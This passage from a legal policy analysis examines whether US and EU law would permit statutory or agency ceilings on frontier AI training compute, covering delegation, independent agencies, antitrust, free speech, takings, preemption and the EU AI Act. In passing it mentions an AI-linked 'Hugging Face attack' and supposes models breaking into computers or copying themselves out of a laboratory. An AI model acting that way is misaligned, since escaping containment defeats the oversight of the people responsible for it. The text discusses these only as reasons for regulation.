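The safety formula would very probably survive too. In 2001 the Court unanimously upheld a power to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health", which is vaguer. If the approved tests worked at a growth rate of 0.3 OOM but not at 0.5, the agency would have to choose 0.3, and a court could check that it had. But Congress should write the conditions as requirements. The statute in the phone case listed several criteria for the FCC to "consider", and the FCC won partly because the majority read them as mandatory, while the three dissenters read them as little more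 than suggestions.

Scientific uncertainty threatens the formula more than the delegation rule does. If, as Westover and Sheffield argue, nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, the agency may be unable to show that either condition holds. A developer could then challenge the agency's chosen rate as arbitrary. Congress could avoid much of this problem by stating in the law what happens when the tests are inconclusive. For example, the previous year's limit could stay in place.

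The open clause would probably survive as well, though in a weaker form than its drafters intended. Courts have upheld powers to regulate in the "public interest" by reading those words in light of the rest of the statute. In 1980 the Supreme Court did something similar with the word "safe". The federal workplace safety agency had cut the limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. Four justices reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, so the agency first had to show that the existing level posed a significant risk. It had not done so, and the Court struck down the new limit. A fifth justice, William Rehnquist, would have struck down the provision itself as an unlawful delegation.

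If a court read the open clause that way, the agency would have to show that growth at the existing pace posed a significant risk before it could slow anybody down. Many supporters want a ceiling because they don't think society can safely wait for such proof, so a clause setting conditions that must be met before growth may continue would serve them better. The draft SAFE AI Act lets the government require growth limits but sets no rate, and its sponsors have the same reason to spell out the conditions.

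The Court could make the test stricter. Justice Gorsuch has proposed that Congress set a clear standard and leave agencies to "fill up the details". Under that test, the fixed schedule would pass, the open clause would fail, and whether the safety formula passed would depend on how measurable its conditions were. Bull suggests that as many as six justices may be willing to move toward a stricter test, but only Justices Thomas and Alito joined Gorsuch's dissent in the phone case. Justice Kavanaugh, whose vote Gorsuch would need, defended the existing test in that case. He added that courts give Congress more room when it delegates power over national security and foreign policy, which might make a ceiling that carried out a treaty easier to defend.

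### The refrigerant precedent

Congress has already set a limit on an industry by statute and left an agency to divide it among companies. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are used in refrigerators and air conditioners, are powerful greenhouse gases. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 requires the country to cut their production and consumption by 85% by 2036. The act defines the baseline, which is mostly the yearly average for 2011 to 2013, and caps how much companies may produce or consume in each period.

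| Years | Maximum, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 90% |
| 2024–2028 | 60% |
| 2029–2033 | 30% |
| 2034–2035 | 20% |
| From 2036 | 15% |

Nobody may make or import HFCs without an allowance, and companies can trade allowances. The act leaves the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide who gets them but gives it little guidance on how. The EPA averaged each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019 and gave the company a proportional share of the total.

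Choice Refrigerants, a small company, argued that this was an unlawful delegation because the EPA could in theory give the allowances to anyone. Writing for a unanimous panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, Pan (2025) rejected the argument in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Congress had modelled the act on its earlier programmes for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, under which the EPA had also allotted allowances by market share, so the agency knew from that history what to do. Pan added that Congress can leave an agency considerable discretion within a narrow sphere, and called the division of allowances the sort of technical issue that needs little guidance.

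Choice petitioned the Supreme Court to hear the case and, if the act passed the intelligible principle test, to reconsider the test (Choice Refrigerants, 2026). On June 22, 2026, the Court declined to hear the case (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power*, 2026). The refusal leaves the D.C. Circuit's decision standing but does not endorse it.

For AI, the precedent strongly supports a fixed schedule but is much less relevant to a flexible one. Choice challenged only how the allowances were divided. It did not argue that Congress had delegated the power to set the total, because Congress had set the total in the statute. A regulator that chose the AI industry's total each year would have to rely on cases like *Yakus* instead.

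The sharing method would also work oddly for compute. Suppose Congress allowed 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP of frontier training in 2028, and three developers had past averages of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 × 10²⁷. They would receive 3, 2 and 1 × 10²⁷. A newcomer would get nothing and would have to buy allowances from a rival. If the two smaller developers sold theirs to the largest, it could put all 6 × 10²⁷ into a single model. It hardly matters which company emits a tonne of greenhouse gas, but if the danger from AI comes from the most capable model, Congress would have to cap each training run as well as the total.

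Another refrigerant company, IGas, objected that the EPA had left out data from 2020. The agency had given several reasons, including the pandemic and a concern that companies had stockpiled HFCs once they expected a law. The court upheld the choice because the pandemic had made 2020 unusual and using new figures would disrupt the market, so the court did not need to consider stockpiling. AI developers who expected a limit would have the same incentive to inflate their baselines, in their case with one last large training run. An agency could probably base its limits on earlier years if it explained why.

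The EPA did lose one case under the act, over rules that required companies to put QR codes on HFC containers and to use refillable cylinders, partly to catch smugglers. The D.C. Circuit struck down both rules because the agency could not identify a statute that authorized them, according to Justia's *Heating, Air-Conditioning, & Refrigeration Distributors International v. EPA* (2023). A regulator with the power to allot a limited quantity therefore can't assume that it may track that quantity however it likes. If Congress wants a regulator to inspect data centres, it should expressly authorize those inspections.

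### An agency or commission

People who fear political pressure on the regulator often want an independent commission, whose members the president cannot fire over policy disagreements. The Supreme Court ruled out such protection for most regulators in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, six justices held that this restriction was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it.

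Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that anyone who carries out a law against private parties uses the president's power and must answer to the president. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. A regulator that set a growth limit and penalized developers for breaking it would have similar powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that the ruling likely applies to other commissions with such powers.

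The constitution also restricts how regulators get their jobs. The president must nominate a "principal" officer, such as the head of an agency, and the Senate must confirm the choice. Congress can let a department head appoint "inferior" officers, who work under somebody else's supervision.

So a president who wanted faster growth could replace the regulator with somebody willing to relax the limit, and one with a grudge against a developer could look for somebody willing to tighten it. New appointees would still have to follow the statute and defend their reasons in court. Those checks would be weak under an open clause, but an appointee could not change a fixed schedule, only fail to enforce it. *Slaughter* therefore gives Congress a good reason to settle more of the limit itself than the delegation rule requires. A Congress that legislates on AI now will know that presidents will control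 the commissions it empowers, and Gorsuch asked in a concurring opinion whether earlier Congresses would have given commissions so much power if they had known this.

If Congress still protected the regulator from being fired, a court would probably strike down that protection and leave the ceiling in force, because the Supreme Court has usually done so with such statutes.

The Federal Reserve may be an exception. The justices did not let Trump remove a member of its board, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. Roberts linked the Fed's possible special status to the early national banks, which presidents never fully controlled. A "Federal Reserve for AI" would have no such history.

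An independent office that measures but does not regulate is a more promising option. Roberts accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work, such as investigating and reporting. An AI office could test models and recommend next year's limit, which Congress or the Commerce Department could then adopt. The recommendation could not bind anyone automatically. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court struck down a budget law that required the president to make spending cuts calculated by the Comptroller General, an official whom Congress could remove.

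### A specialist tribunal

The Copyright Royalty Board is a good model of a narrow body with a large effect. Its three judges set the royalties that internet radio stations and some other users pay for music under licences that copyright owners cannot refuse. One judge must know copyright law and another must know economics. For internet radio, the judges must by statute set the rate that a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed on. The parties first try to settle. If they fail, they exchange evidence and call expert witnesses, and the judges set rates for five years.

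A growth tribunal could do the same with the safety formula. Developers, independent researchers and the government would present evidence on whether the tests worked and whether developers could contain their models, and the judges would set the rate. Cross-examination would expose weak evidence on every side. But royalty cases often last about two years, and at its historical rate training compute grows 16- to 25-fold in that time, so the statute would need an interim limit until the tribunal ruled.

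A flaw in how the Board's judges were appointed once voided one of its decisions. In *Intercollegiate Broadcasting System v. Copyright Royalty Board* (2012), a group of college radio stations challenged a minimum fee of $500 a year. The Librarian of Congress appointed the judges but could dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect of duty, and had little power to correct their decisions. The D.C. Circuit held that this independence made them principal officers, whom only the president could appoint, with the Senate's consent. The court struck out the restriction on dismissal, which made them inferior officers whom the Librarian could appoint. But it also threw out the fee, and a newly appointed board did not decide the matter again until 2014, the fourth year of a five-year rate period. A similar mistake could leave an AI ceiling unenforceable for several generations of models.

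Congress could avoid an Appointments Clause problem by having the president nominate the tribunal's members and the Senate confirm them. Alternatively, it could let the Secretary of Commerce appoint them, dismiss them at will and review their decisions. The second arrangement would be quicker to set up but would give the tribunal hardly any independence.

*Slaughter* left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialized bodies such as the Tax Court from being fired. A tribunal that only heard individual developers' requests for exemptions would have a fair claim to any protection those judges have. A tribunal that set next year's limit for the whole industry would be making rules, and the President could probably fire its members as easily as FTC commissioners.

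### An ordinary federal court

Federal judges serve for life, so they already have the independence that a commission can no longer get, but the Constitution limits them to deciding cases. *Prentis v. Atlantic Coast Line* (1908) arose after a Virginia commission had set railway fares. Justice Holmes wrote that a court determines liability under existing law, based on past or present facts, whereas setting a rate makes a new rule for the future. Setting a rate is therefore legislative work, even if the body that does it looks like a court.

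*Keller v. Potomac Electric Power Co.* (1923) applied the distinction to Congress. A statute let District of Columbia courts revise a commission's decisions about an electricity company and allowed appeals to the Supreme Court. The justices accepted the local courts' role because Congress governs the District much as a state legislature governs a state. They refused to take part in revising the decisions themselves because Congress could not give them legislative or administrative work.

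Anthropic's AEGIS draft stays within this limit because the judge would apply a statutory test to evidence about one model. If Congress instead asked the judge to decide how fast the industry should grow next year, the judge would have no existing rule to apply.

Federal judges do set future prices in one unusual setting. Under an antitrust settlement, a court in New York decides what broadcasters and others must pay the music licensing group ASCAP when the two sides cannot agree. The court's power comes from ASCAP's consent to the settlement. A company that Public Citizen is suing could likewise consent to a limit on its own training runs.

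### An industry body under supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that regulates American securities brokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) reports that several prominent people want a similar body for frontier AI, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Senator Dave McCormick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Companies would have to join and pay for the body, which would examine their models before release and monitor them afterwards. Its rules would have the force of law, but a government agency could direct or veto them. A company could appeal to that agency and then to a federal court.

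The proposal mainly concerns testing, but Congress could ask the same body to set a growth limit. An industry body could pay enough to hire engineers from the developers and could revise its rules quickly. But Congress would be asking the leading companies to decide how fast they and their rivals may grow.

The Supreme Court dealt with that danger in two cases about coal. In 1936 it struck down a law that let a majority of large producers fix wages and hours for the rest, because the law gave private businesses power over their competitors. Congress then let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal agency could approve, reject or change, and the Court upheld this arrangement in 1940. In the phone case, the Court followed the 1940 decision. A private company calculates the figures the FCC uses to set each quarter's payments, and the Court found this lawful because the figures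 have no effect until the FCC approves them.

An AI industry body could therefore calculate a growth limit and send it to the Commerce Department for approval. The test is lenient, since the Court did not object that the FCC rarely changes the figures. A department with no experts of its own could approve whatever the developers proposed and still satisfy the test.

Punishment by a private body needs closer government supervision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA had tried to expel a brokerage firm through a fast-track procedure, which would have forced it out of the brokerage business before the SEC could review the expulsion. The D.C. Circuit let the proceeding continue but barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the case, because the firm was likely to show that a private body was using government power without supervision. By the same reasoning, an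 AI body could investigate a developer for exceeding the limit, but the Commerce Department should decide the case before the developer has to stop training.

Morgan, a lawyer at the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation, thinks no AI version of FINRA can be lawful. Morgan argues that people who examine companies, write regulations and enforce federal law use executive power, so they must be officers appointed by the president or another authorized official. FINRA's staff are not appointed this way, so Morgan concludes that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Morgan's article presents this as settled, but the foundation had made the argument in a pending case only weeks earlier, and the *Alpine* court did not decide it.

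Agency supervision would answer much of the objection. If the Secretary of Commerce adopted every limit and approved every penalty, the body's staff would be advisers, who need no presidential appointment. Congress has already fixed the law behind one private regulator by strengthening agency supervision. In 2020 it set up a private authority to write safety rules for horse racing, and the FTC could reject a rule only if it was inconsistent with the statute or with existing rules. A federal appeals court struck the law down in November 2022. About six weeks later, Congress gave the FTC power to change the rules itself, and another appeals court upheld the revised law in 2023.

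But supervision also removes much of the reason for having an industry body. If the Commerce Department must understand each recommendation well enough to change it, the department has to hire many of the experts the body was supposed to supply.

### Limits that developers agree among themselves

Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down, without a regulator. The delegation rules would not apply, because nobody would be using government power, but antitrust law would. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to limit output is one of the clearest violations. A company can face a criminal fine of up to $100 million, and its executives can face up to ten years in prison. Customers can sue for three times their losses.

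Suppose three developers agree that none will increase its largest training run by more than half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) a year. A customer could complain that without the agreement, competition would have produced a better model sooner and at a lower price. The Justice Department brought a similar case in 1969, when it accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled.

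Courts have been unwilling to hear the kind of defence that developers would raise. Developers would argue, perhaps correctly, that their delay protects the public, whereas the carmakers' delay harmed it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding for fear that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An argument that the AI race itself is unsafe conflicts directly with that ruling.

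Without much legal risk, companies can each slow down on their own, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, or lobby together for a law. Common safety tests and shared warnings about security flaws are also easier to defend, because courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition. Anthropic's position that it will wait longer if its competitors do is riskier, because the FTC has sometimes treated an invitation to restrict competition as unlawful even when no rival accepted.

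This is why developers who want to coordinate seek an antitrust waiver, and Amodei's call for government support is much the same request. The Justice Department could tell the companies that it did not intend to sue, but a state or a customer still could. Full protection has to come from Congress, either through a new exemption or through the Defense Production Act's existing provision for voluntary agreements. A new exemption could copy that provision's safeguards, under which officials attend the companies' meetings, a transcript is kept, and each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. Congress could also confine the waiver to training limits and waiting periods, so that the companies could not use their meetings to discuss prices or salaries.

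A waiver would allow developers to keep an agreement but would not make them join or stay in it. If Congress let the signatories impose their limit on companies that had refused to sign, it would repeat the mistake of the coal law that the Supreme Court struck down in 1936. Congress could lawfully bind those companies through a statute that stated the limit's purpose and required the Commerce Department to review the agreed limit and adopt it as a rule.

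## Developers' constitutional objections: speech, property and interstate commerce

Suppose Congress enacts the safety formula and the Commerce Department uses it to limit growth to 0.5 OOM (about 3.2-fold) a year. A developer that wants to go from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP can no longer object that the department lacks authority, but it can still invoke its constitutional rights to free speech, compensation for property the government takes, and fair procedure, which bind Congress too. If a state had set the limit, the developer could also argue that no single state may govern a national market.

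### Whether a model is speech

In the 1990s, when export rules treated encryption programs as munitions, judges first had to decide whether the First Amendment covers software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, could not publish the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle, without a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained that speech. The court then withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so *Bernstein* binds no other court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what a program does when it runs.

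Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude from such cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. Engineers write algorithms and discuss them with other engineers, but they don't read model weights to learn each other's ideas. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose design may be expressive although its lift shafts are not. The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because a language model's whole function is to produce expression.

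A developer would therefore have a stronger free-speech claim based on the model's answers than on its weights. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, declined at that stage of the case to treat a chatbot's words as speech. The think tank TechFreedom calls that position contrary to law and logic in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026). The law professor Peter Salib thinks AI outputs are nobody's protected speech, which would give lawmakers wide but not unlimited freedom to make safety rules. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) takes the opposite view, relying on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects social media companies' choices about which posts to show.

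The Supreme Court has not settled how the First Amendment applies to AI. Sunstein points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2024) that a restriction on AI can raise a serious free speech issue if it affects human speakers or listeners, even though the AI is not human. Millions of people use models to write and to learn, so Congress should assume that some protection applies.

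### Limits on compute and limits on what a model can say

The level of scrutiny then depends on whether the law is content-neutral, meaning that it applies regardless of what anybody says. A limit on FLOP looks neutral, because it treats a model that writes sonnets the same as one that writes propaganda. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws, so the government must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

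A federal compute limit would probably survive intermediate scrutiny under the First Amendment. In January 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that this test applied to the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The justices accepted the government's predictions about national security and upheld the law, although about 170 million Americans used the app. A limit on the pace of compute growth would burden speech much less than that law, because every existing model would stay available and developers could train larger ones each year.

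The best precedent for developers is *Minneapolis Star* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only 14 of the state's 388 paid newspapers owed anything in 1974. The Supreme Court struck the tax down because it singled out the press and, within it, a few large papers. A developer could argue that AI companies need compute as newspapers need ink, and that a frontier limit also affects only a few companies. But Minnesota could have raised the revenue it wanted by taxing every business, whereas the government could not reduce the danger from frontier training by regulating businesses that don't do it.

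Congress would still need evidence for the rate it chose. Nardo's 0.2 OOM a year, which has no stated connection to a level of danger, would be hard to defend even under this test.

Capability limits are legally riskier than compute limits, because capability often means what a model can say. A rule that no model may explain how to make a nerve agent is content-based, since a judge has to read the model's answer to know whether the developer broke the rule. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such rules, so the government must show a compelling interest and tailor the rule narrowly to it. Most laws fail this test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an exception, the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that those groups were about to attack the United States.

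Mark and Scher think a court would find biological weapons a compelling concern more readily than loss of control, which might seem too abstract. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet seen AI cause destruction. The Hugging Face attack has since weakened that objection, though minor damage to one company is far from proof of a catastrophe. Congress could also avoid much of the problem by limiting what models do, such as breaking into computers or copying themselves, instead of what they can explain. A cap on a model's power to persuade people would be about the hardest limit to defend in court.

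### Licences as prior restraints

A law that requires permission before someone speaks is a prior restraint, and courts distrust these more than punishment afterwards. Mark and Scher distinguish a "classic" prior restraint, which directly forbids a publication, from an "administrative" one, which requires a licence. Courts presume that a classic restraint is unconstitutional. A licensing scheme can survive if it sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, allows judicial review and makes the government justify a refusal. Mark and Scher predict that courts would probably let the government license frontier models with these safeguards, and that a content-neutral scheme might not need all of them. They warn that an outright ban on development could come close to a classic restraint.

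The version of the paper just described classifies licensing as an administrative prior restraint. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) is the version on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works. Its abstract says only that free speech protection "does not foreclose regulation", without mentioning prior restraint. The institute adds that the topic is outside its team's expertise and calls the analysis a starting point. The prediction about licensing is plausible, but no court has tested it on an AI model.

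The warning about bans seems overstated for a level cap on compute, which forbids no particular message. It applies more strongly to Sanders and Casar's ban, which defines the forbidden systems by their cognitive abilities. A waiting period is less vulnerable to a speech challenge than either, because it only restricts how a company uses its own model in its own research.

Powers to halt a model are more open to a free-speech challenge if the danger is in the model's answers. The July FRONTIER Act allows a delay of up to 45 days before judicial review, and a developer could object that this is too long. The Supreme Court ruled in 1965, in a case about Maryland's film censors, that the government must go to court promptly when it suppresses speech. Anthropic's AEGIS draft avoids this problem by requiring the government to get a judge's order before a halt.

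A legislature might also want to restrict research papers on better algorithms, which let developers get more out of permitted compute. That would be a prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, a test it failed in 1971 when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published much of the same information.

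### An idle data centre

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. A rule that only restricts how owners use their property can also be a taking if it goes too far. In *Penn Central* (1978), New York City had rejected the owner's plans for an office tower of more than 50 storeys above Grand Central Terminal. The Supreme Court weighed the owner's economic loss, the expectations on which it had invested, and the character of the government's action, and held that the city had not taken the owner's property.

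In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners challenged a planning agency that had halted building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a land-use plan. They argued that a complete ban automatically required compensation, however short it was. Six U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed and said courts should weigh such cases under *Penn Central*. The justices reasoned that land recovers its value when the ban ends, though they suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

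A developer might spend $10 billion on a data centre for its 10²⁸ FLOP model, only for the pace limit to allow a third of that training run this year. The developer could still use the chips to answer customers' requests the rest of the time, and could rent them out. If the centre is then worth $7 billion, the developer has lost 30%. The *Penn Central* opinion cited earlier decisions that had denied compensation for losses of 75% and more. The developer also cannot claim a total loss by treating the right to train as a separate piece of property, because courts look at the property as a whole.

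A developer's best argument is that chips, unlike land, permanently lose value while a ban keeps them idle. If a chip has a useful life of five years, a 32-month ban on using it destroys more than half of that life. But the Supreme Court has said that owners of goods used in business should expect regulation more than landowners do. Anyone who built after the summer of 2026, when industry leaders were themselves asking for limits, also had reason to expect regulation, and so has a weaker claim than a company that broke ground in 2023.

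Courts have been unsympathetic to similar claims over pandemic restrictions. In the *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss* (2025), a federal judge in California rejected landlords' *Penn Central* claims over bans on evicting tenants who did not pay rent, although the landlords alleged substantial losses.

The takings objection is weak against a pace limit and only somewhat stronger against a permanent level cap. It is also weak against a halt order, because the government rarely has to compensate people when it stops them from using their property dangerously. It would be much stronger against the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, under which governments would gather chips into monitored facilities. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay farmers for raisins it required them to set aside, and a requirement to hand over chips looks more like that than like zoning. Even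 if a takings claim succeeded, the court would usually award compensation and leave the limit in place.

### What happened to local moratoria

Local governments have already stopped some AI growth by refusing to let companies build. In July 2026, New York Governor Hochul imposed a one-year pause on certain environmental permits for data centres above 50 megawatts, the first pause to cover a whole state, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Developers have sued over several local pauses, and the results so far have depended more on whether the government had legal authority and evidence for the pause than on takings claims.

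Hill County, Texas, repealed its pause within weeks of being sued for $100 million. The suit claimed a taking and also argued that Texas counties have no power to impose such a ban. The developer settled for $100,000 in legal fees, so no judge ruled on the taking. In Imperial County, California, a court found too little evidence of a current and immediate threat to support an emergency moratorium (Dodd, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*, 2026). A North Carolina judge rejected a one-year ban after a developer that had already spent $11 million sued (Beck, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From One-Year Ban*, 2026). But a federal judge dismissed a challenge to Nashville's moratorium, partly because the developer had been inconsistent about the property interest it claimed (Monterose, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, 2026).

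State law can give landowners more protection than the Constitution does. An Arizona statute makes governments compensate landowners when a new land-use law lowers the value of their land, with an exception for public health. A developer is using it to claim more than $54 million from Phoenix over special permits and other rules for data centres, according to KJZZ's *Court* (2026). A state that wants a ceiling should first check whether it has such a statute.

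These cases suggest that Congress should record its evidence before it acts, and should either exempt projects already under way or phase in the limits for them. An exemption for a data centre need not cover every training run a company plans to do there.

### Hearings, clear rules and single targets

The government must also give due process before it deprives anyone of liberty or property. The legislative or rulemaking process meets that requirement for a general rule. In 1915 the Supreme Court rejected a Denver landowner's demand for a hearing before the state raised the taxable value of all property in the city by 40%, because a rule for everybody does not require individual hearings. A pace limit or level cap that covers every frontier developer is the same kind of rule. The due process objection becomes serious only if the regulator sets a different limit for each company.

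Decisions about one company usually require notice and a hearing. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia moved to suspend an uninsured driver's licence after a child cycled into his car. The Supreme Court held that the state first had to give him a hearing on whether he might have been at fault. Mark and Scher infer that a regulator may need to give a developer a hearing before revoking its licence. They suggest that licences should expire unless renewed, because a company has a weaker claim to a licence with a fixed end date.

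Courts decide how much procedure is required by weighing the company's interest, the chance of a mistake and the burden of more procedure. In an emergency, the government can act before holding a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago's inspectors destroy spoiled poultry before its owner had a hearing. FRONTIER's hearing procedure would probably satisfy the due process requirement, even if a judge thought it too slow for a restriction on speech.

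Criminal penalties raise a different problem, because a criminal law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. Sanders and Casar's bill could send developers to prison under a definition of superintelligence so broad that an engineer could not tell whether building the next model would be a crime. A cap set in FLOP avoids this problem if the law explains how to count them.

A regulator that treats one company differently needs a reason it can prove. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot easement from a homeowner before it would connect her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from others. The Supreme Court let her sue although she belonged to no protected group. A developer would rarely win such a claim against a regulator that kept records of the developer's failed safety tests. Evidence of a grudge would make the developer's case much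 stronger, as the California ruling on retaliation against Anthropic suggests.

### A ceiling set by one state

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has not acted, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, relies on this rule in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* to criticize state bills that would affect developers far beyond the state's borders.

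That argument lost much of its force in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, and nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule, and five upheld the dismissal of the case. Most of the justices kept an older test, under which a court can strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, but they disagreed about how to apply it.

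A state ceiling could take several forms, and *Ross* protects some better than others:

- **A ban on offering a model in the state** if its training exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP closely resembles the pork law. It has a good chance of surviving.
- **A ban on large training runs inside the state** regulates local conduct and is the easiest to defend. It is also easy to avoid by training in Texas.
- **A ban on large training runs anywhere** by a company that does business in the state is the most vulnerable, because it directly regulates what happens in other states. California could argue that engineers in San Francisco direct the work, but that would not cover a developer based elsewhere.

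A pace limit adds a practical burden if states choose different rates. If California allowed growth of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and New York allowed 0.3, a developer that wanted to sell one model in both states would have to keep to New York's rate. A state halt order that withdraws one dangerous model from local users is much easier to justify, because the burden is narrower and the benefit to residents is clear.

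The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) suggests that private companies may be better places than states to experiment with AI rules, but concedes that private governance tends to work only in competitive markets. Supporters of a ceiling see competition among frontier developers as the reason voluntary restraint fails.

### Federal preemption

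Even if *Ross* allows a state ceiling, Congress can displace it, because a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. President Trump can't do so alone. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission later proposed a statement that some of them conflict with federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

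The bills since then would affect a ceiling in very different ways. A House draft from June would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That would almost certainly block a state growth limit. If training compute kept growing at its historical rate, it would increase 64- to 125-fold over those three years. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said of a similar provision that "three years is a lifetime in AI," as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

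The July FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A growth limit is none of these, so a state limit might survive. Developers would argue that it interferes with the federal scheme, and a court might agree. That argument would be harder to make under Trahan's revision, which would leave stronger state laws in force.

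A state limit on AI growth has few likely political supporters. MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* (2026) explains that the White House's March framework calls AI development "inherently interstate" and leaves states more room to regulate how people use AI. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association proposed a similar division in November, when it asked Congress to oversee national and international risks and leave states their authority over uses. Under both divisions, a limit on how much compute a training run may use would be a federal matter.

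States could try to slow growth through laws that do not mention AI, such as limits on power or water use, since many preemption proposals exempt "generally applicable" laws. But LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) found no cases that make clear what the phrase would cover. A rule for every large user of electricity would be more likely to qualify than one written for data centres alone.

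## Whether a ceiling would be lawful in the European Union and Britain

The European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to require a developer to take a frontier model off the market. Congress has only debated such a power. Britain has no general AI statute, but its Parliament would face fewer legal obstacles to enacting a ceiling than Congress or the EU would.

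### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those whose advanced capabilities could cause widespread harm to health, safety, rights or society. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission is reviewing that figure, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

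A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, though it may argue that the model is an exception. The developer's duties under Article 55, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, then include reducing systemic risks from the model's development as well as from its sale or use.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can demand documents from a company and, if these are not enough, evaluate its model. The Commission's testers may get the same access as the company's employees, including to the weights.

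Under Article 93, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are binding in practice, because the Commission can fine a company that ignores them. The grounds are also wider than in the American bills, since the European rules cover societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, as CSIS notes.

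Withdrawing a model from the European market would cost the developer sales there but leave it free to train a larger one. A request to reduce risk might also cover training, because Article 55 mentions risks from development. For example, if a model had copied itself out of a laboratory, the Commission could try to stop the company from training a bigger version until it fixed its containment. The Commission would still have to evaluate a particular model and identify a risk to Europe.

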